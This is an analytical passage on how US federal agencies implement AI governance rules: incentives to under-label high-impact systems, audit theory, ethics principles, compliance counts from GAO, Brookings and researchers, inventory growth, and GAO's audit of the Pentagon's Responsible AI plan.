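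Suppose that labelling a system correctly adds 200 hours of work, and that a team that under-labels it, i.e., puts it in a lower class than it belongs in, faces a 5 percent chance of a check and a penalty of 1,000 hours. The expected penalty is 50 hours, so under-labelling saves 150 hours on average. It saves time until the chance of a check reaches 20 percent, where the expected penalty equals the 200 hours of work. If the chance stayed at 5 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 4,000 hours before under-labelling lost time. If the penalty were below 200 hours, under-labelling would save time even if someone checked every system.

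This assumes that the official cares only about hours, knows the odds, and treats a small chance of a large loss the same as a certain loss of the average size. It also assumes that every check is accurate, that the penalty falls on the people who chose the label, and that the 200 hours of work bring the office no benefit. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time changes the threshold substantially.

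| Change to the example | Chance of a check above which the honest label pays |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A check exposes a wrong label only half the time | 40% |
| An office that is caught must also do the 200 hours of work | 17% |
| Applicants can sue, with an expected cost to the office of 100 hours | 10% |
| The official would give up 150 hours to do the job properly | 5% |

The second row is realistic, because "principal basis" is vague enough for an official to defend many labels in good faith. The last row shows the effect of professional pride, which is as strong as that of quadrupling the number of checks. A law may raise the penalty or let applicants bring their own cases, though the 2020 order did neither. It may also change what officials think they ought to do, since many people obey statutes they would never be caught breaking. Fear of blame has a similar effect. An official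 who dreads a public scandal will count a 5 percent chance of one as a loss of more than 50 hours, as in Pahlka's picture of the cautious bureaucrat.

Auditors can also choose where to look. If 1,000 systems lack the label and auditors can examine 50 a year, each system has a 5 percent chance of being examined. If auditors choose only from the 200 that help decide loans, jobs or benefits, each of those has a 25 percent chance, enough to make honesty the better choice without hiring more auditors.

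The example can't show that agencies behave this way. Some agencies have reclassified systems, and the Dutch national auditor has pointed to the same temptation with low-risk labels, but an agency may also have a good reason to change a label. The pattern of mistakes would be better evidence. If officials mislabel systems because they lack time or training, the mistakes should go in both directions, with some harmless tools labeled high-impact. If they are responding to incentives, almost all the mistakes should favor the label with fewer requirements, most often for the systems where the safeguards are most burdensome.

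### Audits that produce records

The calculation assumes that a check reveals the truth. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, doubts that most checks do. His book *The Audit Society* (1997) describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when audits of medicine, teaching, technology, environmental performance and value for money joined the older audit of accounts. Auditors can't easily inspect good teaching or good medicine, so organizations produce things that auditors can inspect, such as plans, logs and signatures, and set up systems of control largely to be auditable. The political scientist Bogdanor, reviewing the book in *In checking, we trust*, agreed with its conclusion that this checking was unlikely to make institutions more transparent or democratic.

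To find out whether the loan office's fraud model belongs in the high-impact class, an auditor would have to look at how analysts use the score. Asking for the written explanation that OMB requires when an official rebuts the presumption takes much less work. Suppose that the explanation takes 10 hours to write and that any competent one passes. The office could then be checked on every system every year and still save 190 hours on each by leaving the label off. Checking every explanation would therefore not deter the office, although a 25 percent chance of a check on what the analysts do would. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also predicts that the office will shift effort to the explanation, which is now the measured task, and away from work the auditor doesn't see.

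Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, acknowledges that critics of *The Audit Society* objected to its focus on Britain, its choice of cases, and its lack of a mechanism by which auditing spreads and persists. He had already proposed one in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019), where he asks why auditing keeps growing when so many of the people subject to it complain that it distorts their work. His answer is the audit trail, the chain of records that links an activity to a reported result. People who have to produce the trail year after year start to think in its terms. They may know that the numbers leave out much of what matters, yet they come to treat them as the facts and extend the method to new areas without being told to. Outside requirements grow too. British universities, which already reported on the quality of their research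 and teaching, later had to report on the social and economic effects of their research.

This later work is less gloomy than the book. Power argues that a value nobody records may not exist in practice in an organization, and that accounting can make it real. In an example he borrows from the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood, health economists had the idea of a cost of patient care, but hospitals could not act on it until accountants worked out how to calculate it. The same applies to the 400 firms the loan office wrongly delayed. Until someone records how many flags prove false, no manager can be asked to reduce the number. On this view, whether an audit does good or harm depends on whether its trail leads back to something that matters, and whether people keep asking if it does. Power's argument is theoretical, and researchers have had to test the effect of audits in controlled trials.

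### Why principles work better in medicine

By 2019, at least 84 public and private bodies had issued statements of AI ethics, and reviewers found them converging on principles much like the four of medical ethics, which ask doctors to respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and act justly. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, argued that medicine's principles depend for their success on four supports that AI development lacks. The last column of the table applies his argument to a US agency.

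| Support | In medicine | For AI in a US agency |
|---|---|---|
| Common aims and duties | Doctors must put the patient's interests first | Officials serve the public, but none represents the individual loan applicant |
| Professional history and norms | Detailed codes, which the profession revises after failures | Staff from many disciplines, with no common account of good practice |
| Proven methods for applying principles | Ethics committees, accreditation, precedents | OMB's minimum practices and GAO's framework, both recent |
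| Accountability | Malpractice suits, loss of a license | Reports by GAO and inspectors general |

Medicine took a long time to build each of these supports. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and was paternalistic about patients. Rules on research followed abuses, including the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers have no comparable history, and they often never meet the people their systems affect.

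Mittelstadt also thinks that the agreement on principles is partly an illusion. Everyone accepts that AI should be fair because the word doesn't settle what fairness requires. The loan office could call its model fair if it wrongly flags honest rural and urban firms equally often, or if a flag is equally likely to be correct for both. If fraud is more common in one group, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy both definitions, so somebody must choose. Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle doesn't extend to the rules derived from it, so each rule needs its own justification. Matland made a similar point about vague policies, but expected vagueness to let sites experiment, while Mittelstadt expects it to produce conflicting rules.

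He wrote mainly about companies, whose first duty is to shareholders, and he concedes that a commitment to public service may be implicit in government institutions. The first of his four points, about duty, is therefore weaker for agencies. Comparing the two could test which points matter most. Agencies should follow their principles better than companies do if duty matters most, and about equally badly if methods and accountability matter more.

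One response to him, *Embedded ethics* (2022), proposes putting ethicists on the teams that develop medical AI. It accepts the four gaps but argues that they are smaller in medicine, where the norms already exist. The same should be true of other fields with strong professions, such as auditing or air safety, and less true of a fraud-detection model that no profession is responsible for. *Embedded ethics* adds that even willing developers often lack the training and resources to act on ethical problems, which is an explanation based on capacity rather than incentives.

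Another reply is that Mittelstadt expects the wrong thing of principles. Seger (2022), in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, agrees that they are a poor starting point for writing rules but suggests that they may still influence the culture of the people who build AI. In the labelling example, that influence would lead the official to give up 150 hours to do the job properly. This is plausible, but such influence is slow and hard to distinguish from mere talk.

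Principles may also guide medical practice less than the comparison with AI suggests. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* (2025) cites an objection by the philosophers Clouser and Gert that even the medical principles do not guide action and are "merely names" for matters worth considering. Mittelstadt himself notes that doctors rarely cite high-level principles in clinical decisions, which they make within the policies of their institutions. If so, medical practice depends mostly on licensing boards, ethics committees and lawsuits, which strengthens his case for building such institutions around AI.

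The gap in methods, at least, has started to close. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) describes how defence organizations now publish guidance on applying AI principles. But Mittelstadt asked for methods with a proven record, and publishing guidance does not show that it works.

His proposals include independent audits and licenses for developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems built for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. A license would give developers something to lose, which an agency's internal rules do not. Licensing would do less to fix self-classification, because the official who decides whether the fraud model is high-impact usually didn't build it and would have no license to lose.

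## Counting compliance across US federal agencies

The theories of incentives, capacity and decentralization lead to different predictions about which agencies will follow which rules, so a natural first test is to count how many comply. Researchers at Stanford, GAO and several news outlets have each checked many agencies against a list of duties. Most relied on what agencies had published, so their counts can't distinguish an agency that did the work without posting anything from one that did nothing.

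### Forty-five duties

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined the 2020 order with the nine principles, a 2019 order on American leadership in AI, and the AI in Government Act. They split the three texts into 45 duties, such as an instruction that an office "shall publish" a report. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that each duty had been carried out. Where a duty was vague, they gave the agencies the benefit of the doubt.

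Their summary gives the share they could verify as "fewer than 40 percent", but the detailed results are lower, at about 27 percent. The paper has two small slips here. The text counts 11 verified duties, although 27 percent of 45 is 12. The results table also seems to have its "implemented" and "not implemented" headings swapped, since it credits agencies with two thirds of the AI in Government Act while the text explains that they met none of its four deadlines. With both corrected, the percentages imply these numbers:

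| Source of the duties | Duties | Verified as done | Not done by the deadline | Could not be determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 2020 order with the nine principles | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The true share could therefore be between 27 percent, if agencies had done none of the 26 undetermined duties, and 84 percent, if they had done them all. For the order that contains the principles, the range is 13 to 88 percent. Many of its duties have no deadline and produce no document, so an outsider has nothing to check.

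Under the two orders, agencies more often carried out duties that had a deadline and a specific product. Deadlines did not help with the AI in Government Act, where OMB or the personnel office always had to act first. Agencies carried out some duties very late. For example, OMB issued its guidance on regulating AI in private industry about 16 months after the deadline.

### Missing plans and missing inventories

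Lawrence and colleagues then checked whether each agency had met two requirements. The first was to publish a plan for regulating AI by May 2021. Of the 41 agencies it probably covered, five had posted a plan by November 2022 and 36 (88 percent) had not. The exact number covered is uncertain because the White House had not published a list of agencies, and the researchers asked for one without success. Some of the 36 may not have had to publish a plan, or may not have known that they had to.

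The five plans also varied widely. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section, which counts as compliance. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), also counted as compliant, identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI, more than 32 collections of relevant information and four planned regulatory actions.

The second duty was to file an inventory of AI use cases, due in March 2022. The order did not specify whether an agency without any AI had to file one, so the researchers calculated the compliance rate for several groups of agencies.

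| Group, counting sub-agencies separately | Agencies | No inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies that the order might cover | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| Agencies with more than 400 employees | 125 | 78 | 62% |
| Agencies already known to use AI | 49 | 23 | 47% |

The last row is the best estimate of real non-compliance, because an earlier survey had found AI in all 49 agencies. The first row includes many small agencies that may have had nothing to report. Subtracting the second row from the first shows that only five of the 95 smallest agencies had an inventory. Small agencies may lack capacity, but they are also the least likely to use AI.

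Even the inventories that existed had large gaps, including two that secrecy cannot explain. Customs and Border Protection uses a facial recognition system to check travelers entering and leaving the country. Its parent department left the system out of its inventory, even though the agency had published six privacy assessments of the system and built a website about it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no AI at all, although the earlier survey had found some there.

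Lawrence and colleagues attribute the record mainly to weak capacity, made worse by vague instructions. After they released their findings in December 2022, eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, posted an inventory or a statement that they had no AI to report, which is harder to explain by weak capacity. A department that can produce a list within months of an embarrassing study probably had enough staff to do so earlier but lacked a reason, although some agencies may already have been preparing their lists. The researchers also mention that officials may have little incentive to take an order seriously when a president signs it weeks before leaving office.

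### What improved by late 2024

In March 2024 OMB told agencies to name a chief AI officer and to publish a compliance plan, or a statement that they used no AI, by late September. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, checked compliance as of October 20, 2024. Among 35 large agencies, 33 had publicly named their officer and 30, or 86 percent, had published a plan or statement. All 24 agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act places under closer OMB supervision had published one, 19 of them on time.

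Wang and colleagues compare the 86 percent with the 12 percent of agencies that had published regulatory plans two years earlier. The comparison exaggerates the gain, because the earlier group included small regulatory commissions, while the later one consisted of large agencies that knew the requirement applied to them. Of all 266 agencies in the study, 55 (about 21 percent) had posted a plan or statement. But the largest agencies did improve. OMB had also begun to require every inventory to appear at a standard web address, and a White House site publicly tracked progress, so a missing document was much easier to notice.

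The plans covered governance structures more often than safeguards. Of the 42 plans the researchers analyzed, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI and 25 reported guidance on generative AI. Fourteen specified safeguards for generative AI, and nine explained how the safeguards worked. Meyer and Rowan would expect this pattern, because outsiders can recognize a committee more easily than a good test. Short public plans may leave out technical detail, though, so more than nine agencies may have worked out how their safeguards operate.

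The new officers had little time or money. About 89 percent of them already held another senior post, most often chief information officer. Nearly two thirds of agencies did not ask Congress for any money specifically for AI. Excluding the Pentagon, those that did requested an average of $270,000 for the officer's operations, which might pay for one or two people. On Bowen's account of joint action, these officers have to go back to every unit that refused or forgot.

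Compliance was lower the next year. The second set of plans was due on September 30, 2025, under the Trump administration's memo. According to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, reporters found about 20 plans, and nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies had published neither a plan nor the AI strategy that was also due. When asked, NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown. The Energy Department described its obstacles in almost the same words as the year before. The shutdown excuses some of the delay, but the high compliance of 2024 was not yet routine.

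### Recommendations that stay open

GAO can interview officials and request documents, so it can tell better than outside researchers whether an agency skipped a requirement or met it without publishing the result. Its December 2023 review covered 23 large civilian agencies. Ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Twenty had inventories of their AI uses, but only five had given complete information on every use. Others left out basic facts, such as whether a system was already running, and two had listed systems they later decided were not AI.

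GAO had closed four of the review's 35 recommendations by July 2024, and it closed no more over the following year. Two of the four concerned job rotation programs for federal employees, and one called for a Department of Transportation plan for regulating AI. The fourth called for a public schedule for OMB's AI policies, and GAO closed it because President Biden's 2023 order on AI contained one. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

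The recommendations closest to the nine principles made the least progress. GAO had told ten agencies to plan how to bring each of their AI applications into line with the 2020 order, or retire those that did not comply. By July 2025 it had closed none of these ten recommendations, and none of the 15 about incomplete inventories. GAO later repeated to Congress that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had not implemented the one it received.

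GAO can leave a recommendation open even when an agency has acted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told GAO that it had carried out its plan, but sent no documents. OMB issued its long-delayed memo in March 2024, but GAO kept that recommendation open because OMB had not given agencies a template for their plans. GAO was strict about proof and Lawrence and colleagues were lenient about vague duties, but both found that most of the work was unfinished or undocumented.

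In September 2025, GAO also identified 94 current government-wide AI requirements, which came from 14 laws, orders and guidance documents. Ten oversight and advisory groups had a role in carrying them out. GAO did not check compliance with them. The requirements change faster than GAO closes its recommendations. Biden's order, for example, contained over 100 requirements and lasted 15 months. Managers who have seen one set of requirements dropped have some reason to wait before starting on the next.

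### How fast federal AI use grew

Any compliance rate also depends on how many AI systems agencies report, and published figures for the growth in that number conflict. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gave an increase of 105 percent, while *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, gave 69 percent. Both use the 2025 inventory of 3,611 use cases but compare it with different versions of the 2024 inventory. The first version, which the White House released in December 2024, listed 1,757 uses at 37 agencies. After late submissions, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* showed 2,133 uses at 41 agencies as of January 23, 2025. The 69 percent figure is the right one because it uses this final total.

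Much of even that increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI but had begun to count research and development projects. The Energy Department's reported uses rose from 79 to 340, and its totals had swung before when the rules on research projects changed.

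| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the first 2024 list | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| With the final 2024 list | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Final list, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Final list, without NASA and Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 40% |

The last row is not necessarily the most accurate, since some of Energy's increase may be real. Other rules lower the total. In 2025, OMB let agencies report common commercial AI separately unless it was high-impact, so the main list might omit a chatbot that thousands of employees use.

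These changes also affect the share of uses labeled risky. In 2024, agencies labeled 351 uses as rights- or safety-impacting, over 16 percent of the total. In 2025, they labeled 445 as high-impact, about 12 percent. Part of the drop comes from NASA, which added some 400 uses but has only one high-impact system. Without NASA, the share fell from about 17 to 14 percent.

### The deadline of April 3, 2026

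FedScoop's survey of 28 agencies about the deadline for the minimum practices describes 15 of them by name.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from text |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported full compliance; filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed systems |
| NASA | Told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails; recorded in its inventory that monitoring rules were unfinished and the independent review not done |
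| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; recorded no appeal process for the two remaining uses |
| EPA | Still checking its systems; relabeled one and had not finished the practices for another |
| Energy | Relabeled two systems; did not reply |
| General Services Administration | Reported that it had ended no system for non-compliance; its inventory does not give risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Listed no high-impact uses |
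| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Did not reply and had posted no updated inventory |

Counting the silent agencies understates their importance, because they include Justice and Homeland Security, which have the most high-impact systems after VA. Homeland Security's include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph a person and search a database for a matching face. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings said this was no excuse because everybody knew the date was coming. Agencies had known most of the content since the 2024 memo.

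An agency that reported nothing publicly may still have acted. In its 2025 compliance plan, the Department of Transportation described a mandatory internal system that records which AI uses are high-impact, which have waivers and how staff are reducing the risks. If the department keeps that system up to date, it may have done most of the work by April, but nobody outside could tell.

The rule that agencies must stop using AI that does not meet required practices seems to have had a small effect. VA moved four systems back to development or retired them, which exempted them from the practices. Labor reported pausing or ending any use that did not meet the standards but did not say how many uses this covered.

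### When the label changes

EPA and Energy reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI systems as not high-impact. EPA reclassified an AI-powered records management system, and Energy reclassified two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. Based on the systems' descriptions, these changes look reasonable. A general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and the original label may have been too cautious.

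Another Department of Energy entry suggests that some officials were confused rather than trying to escape the rules. It covers a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that finds lessons in old documents. The department classified the tool as not high-impact, which put it outside the rules, yet filled in all the risk management fields and recorded a waiver from independent review that the tool didn't need.

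Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses by name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had flagged 207 of these as risky in 2024. They kept the label on 175 and removed it from 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The 32 also included tools that sort threats reported to FBI field offices. Agencies added the label to only eight uses. In more than half of the removals, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

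Agencies downgraded four labels for every one they upgraded. Officials may have chosen lighter labels to avoid work, but the same pattern would appear if they applied the new rule honestly. The 2024 test covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and the 2025 test is narrower, so an official who applied both faithfully would remove some labels and add few. Separating the two explanations would require examining how staff use the 32 tools. Another 144 of the uses that agencies flagged in 2024 are missing from the matched group, and the inventories don't show whether agencies renamed, relabeled or retired them.

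Agencies also placed 110 uses in a new category for AI that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency has decided is not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is hard to judge whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision when the system informs a person, and that asking whether the AI is part of the decision would be much easier. The personnel office took a broader approach in its August 2026 memo on hiring, which FedScoop reported covers AI that checks the quality of a hiring process before a job offer as well as AI that helps evaluate applicants.

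An agency can raise its compliance rate by relabeling systems, without changing its practices. Suppose an agency has ten high-impact systems and has completed the required practices for five. If it relabels four of the other five as not high-impact, its rate rises from 50 to 83 percent. An agency with no high-impact systems has none that could count as noncompliant. The Small Business Administration was in that position in April 2026, and by September its inspector general was asking for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

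### Completed forms and safer systems

Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required risk information. This is hard to reconcile with VA's 90 completed entries. Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses in total, so even if all were in use, 90 complete records would leave at most 80 percent incomplete. Brookings probably analyzed entries from before VA's update, or some of VA's answers fell short of the requirement. The 85 percent figure therefore describes the records shortly before the deadline better than those after it.

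VA's update covered about 810 fields. Staff may have tested and assessed these systems earlier and recorded the work only in March. Friedler noted that VA had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in its first 2025 release, which gives this some support. But someone may instead have filled in the fields without that work having been done. The systems include tools that assist in colonoscopies and breast exams. The inventory fields don't show how often these tools miss a tumor or whether doctors catch the error, which a patient would want to know.

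NASA's case suggests that an agency's inventory is more reliable than its spokesperson's statements. The spokesperson's statement was more favorable than the inventory, which showed that work was unfinished. Inspecting the system might reveal further problems, or might show that the missing review hardly mattered.

The human oversight field has a similar weakness. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). One official's remark doesn't show how common the problem is. But an agency that truthfully records that a person reviews each output when it has ten reviewers can leave the entry unchanged when it has three.

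### Lessons that nobody had to record

OMB also wants agencies to share what they learn from buying AI, through an online collection run by the General Services Administration (GSA). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) studied 13 purchases at the Pentagon, Homeland Security, VA and GSA itself, and 44 related contracts and agreements. Officials at all four agencies told GAO that they were not ready to share lessons because their policies did not require them to collect any. GAO read the policies and confirmed that they had no such requirement.

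Two of the purchases show how agencies lose what their staff learn. VA paid for software called SoKAT that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers. It retired the software in January 2023, before putting it into regular use, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the price. Staff did not record what they had learned, although VA has several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that estimates storm damage from aerial images. Staff noticed that it had trouble telling types of dwellings apart and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record. FEMA extended the model's use for another year and had retired it by February 2026.

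A third purchase shows how an early choice can rule out later monitoring. FEMA wanted AI to help communities plan for natural hazards but could not meet its deadlines with a new contract, so it used an existing one. That contract did not let FEMA require the vendor to test the product after the purchase.

GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they don't represent federal buying as a whole. The agencies also weren't late yet, because GAO assessed the policies in force in September 2025 and OMB had given agencies until December 29, 2025 to update them. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to require records of lessons, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026. Still, staff at four of the government's main AI buyers had not systematically recorded lessons, and they said this was because nobody had told them to. Writing down a lesson needs no new technology, little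 money and no difficult approval, and hardly anyone would oppose it.

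## Audits of three US agencies

Counts of published documents show which agencies missed a requirement but seldom why. Auditors can look for the reasons by reading an agency's files and questioning its staff. In 2026, GAO and two inspectors general published audits of AI management at the Department of Defense, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, and the Small Business Administration (SBA), which guarantees loans to small firms. The Department of Defense had a detailed plan and an office to run it. The IRS had a working oversight team until the team lost most of its staff, and SBA had barely begun to manage its AI.

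### From five principles to 64 tasks

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense said that the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is the most concrete of the five, because it requires staff to be able to detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary set six priorities, called tenets, for applying the principles. They cover governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, how the department develops and buys it, requirements for new systems, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. A 2022 plan, the Pathway, divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. The department calls the whole approach Responsible AI. According to GAO, the plan's reasoning was that trust overcomes hesitancy and speeds adoption, so safety and speed were not supposed to conflict.

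This was a much better starting point than the civilian order's "regularly monitored", because each task had an owner. Yet in April 2026 the Pentagon's records still listed 29 of the 64 lines as incomplete, according to two accounts of GAO's October 2026 report, Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department had finished only 35 in about four years, which suggests that vague wording was not the main obstacle. At that pace the rest would take until about 2029, and perhaps longer, because the early completions included fairly easy tasks such as naming a Responsible AI lead in each part of the department. But the lines differ in size, and some of the 29 may be nearly done.

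| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | Secretary of Defense adopts five ethical principles for AI |
| May 2021 | Deputy Secretary sets six tenets; a Responsible AI council begins work |
| 2022 | Department issues a plan with 64 lines of effort |
| 2023 | Department authorizes ten Responsible AI posts in its central AI office |
| Late 2024 to August 2025 | The council does not meet |
| August 2025 | Department places the AI office under a lower-ranking official |
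| January 2026 | Secretary issues a strategy for an "AI first" force |
| February 2026 | The AI office has filled three of the ten posts |
| April 2026 | The AI office lists 29 of the 64 lines as incomplete |

### A center that guides and components that carry out

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the department's guidance on Responsible AI, oversees policy and provides training. The components (the military services and defense agencies) have to carry out the plan. CDAO officials described this division of work to GAO as a "federated, collaborative approach".

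Delegating to components has advantages. The Navy knows better than a central office how its crews will use a target recognition model, and CDAO could hardly supervise every system. Components had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. But the 2022 plan, like the civilian order, created duties without a budget, and each component had to find its own people and money. Under the department's 2023 strategy, components were also to proceed according to their own maturity ratings, so one that rates itself a beginner can hold itself to a lower standard.

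The Pentagon's central offices have little power to make the military services follow their priorities. Bloomberg Tax's *Pentagon's Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026) reports another GAO finding, that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, has little guarantee that the research the services fund from their own budgets matches his priorities. If he can't steer funded projects, CDAO, which has reported to him since August 2025, will probably struggle to get unfunded tasks done.

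Until that change, CDAO's chief reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. The department wanted an "empowered" officer when it created the post in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the office's acting deputy, Andrew Mapes, defended the move as a way to work faster. He may be right about the products that CDAO builds itself, but the 64 lines of effort need the cooperation of other components, and an office's rank matters more for getting it.

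CDAO had also spent its first years without settled authority. It replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which operated from 2018 to 2022. In November 2024, the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* found that the directives setting up the office were still drafts and that its roles were not clearly defined. The department has since issued a chartering directive, but it moved the office nine months after that finding. A Responsible AI lead in the Army or Navy could reasonably have waited to see who would be in charge.

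### Seven empty posts

In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten Responsible AI posts in CDAO, including one for an ethicist. CDAO had filled three of them by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring.

This appears to be a lack of capacity, and the rest of the department was short of people too. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the Pentagon shed about 10 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025 without consistently analyzing the effects. DefenseScoop described an exodus of senior leaders and technical staff from CDAO itself. According to budget documents, the chief technology officer's part of that office "no longer exists".

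But the department had already approved the ten posts, so somebody chose to leave seven of them empty while AI was one of its highest priorities. Staff numbers depend partly on incentives. It would help to know how many of the seven posts were ever filled. If people held them until the 2025 cuts, the general shortage was probably the cause, but if CDAO never recruited anyone for them in 2023 or 2024, it is more likely that its leaders valued other posts more.

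The Responsible AI Working Council has been the department's permanent forum for coordinating this work since May 2021. CDAO officials acknowledged to GAO, in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and, according to EconoTimes, a government-wide effort on AI risk management. Both are safety work, so it seems that the staff kept working on Responsible AI but devoted their hours to the parts with a visible product, much as Lipsky's caseworkers ration their time.

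Meetings take little staff time. Twenty people meeting for two hours a month would use 40 staff hours, about one person's working week. Calling the meeting, setting the agenda and following up on what people had agreed would take longer, and the center has to do that work. Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had problems that collaboration would have helped with. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan. The Air Force, which was building its own oversight structure, found it hard to learn what other components were doing.

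Bowen thought joint action needs persistence, and the council was the obvious place for it. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again". A charter would take little effort to write and would give members grounds to complain about a missed meeting, but the council could still meet every quarter without deciding anything.

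### Ten components and ten systems

GAO also surveyed ten components between June 12 and August 14, 2025, asking each about one AI use case. The components were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies. The use cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which takes actions as well as answering questions.

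| Subject | Answers from ten components |
|---|---|
| Governance | All ten had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set one up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Requirements for the system | Four reported none that matched the tenets |

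The last row may matter most. When the Pentagon buys a system, the requirements describe what the system must do. A vendor has no obvious reason to build in a tenet that the requirements omit, so the product is likely to lack it too. Some of the 64 lines were meant to bring the principles into each stage of a system's life, but the requirements for four of these ten systems didn't include the principles.

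The answers also fit Meyer and Rowan's theory, since more components had an oversight body than had oversight activities. But the difference is only two respondents, and GAO warned that the findings can't be generalized. The ten cases are under 3 percent of the 378. The survey also took place when the council wasn't meeting or had only just resumed, so coordination may have been at its worst. A respondent who did not know about monitoring may have been describing a system still years from use.

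Components described some practical obstacles, which do not suggest that they were unwilling to comply. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force reported that it couldn't see the data, algorithms or characteristics of its suppliers' models. Filling CDAO's seven posts would not by itself solve either problem. Somebody would have to rebuild the tools for classified networks, and contracts would have to give the government access to the models.

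On this evidence, decentralization and limited capacity together explain the Pentagon's record better than either does alone. A central office with no money to distribute can still persuade ten components if it has enough staff to keep asking. CDAO did not have enough staff, and it also went without the meeting for at least half a year.

### Unfinished work or a different goal

In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy that put the department on "a wartime footing" and set new timelines for AI. GAO reports that it also changed the meaning of Responsible AI, which now means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Usage policies are AI companies' rules on what customers may not do with their models. The strategy also made objectivity a primary criterion for buying models and directed CDAO to bring existing AI policy into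 line with the strategy.

This makes the 29 unfinished lines harder to interpret, because each could be a task that staff neglected or one that leaders no longer want. Neglect is part of the implementation gap, but leaders are entitled to change policy. The new goal can't explain everything, because the council stopped meeting more than a year before the strategy and the inspector general reported the office's unsettled roles in 2024. The strategy may explain why officials don't expect to fill the posts now.

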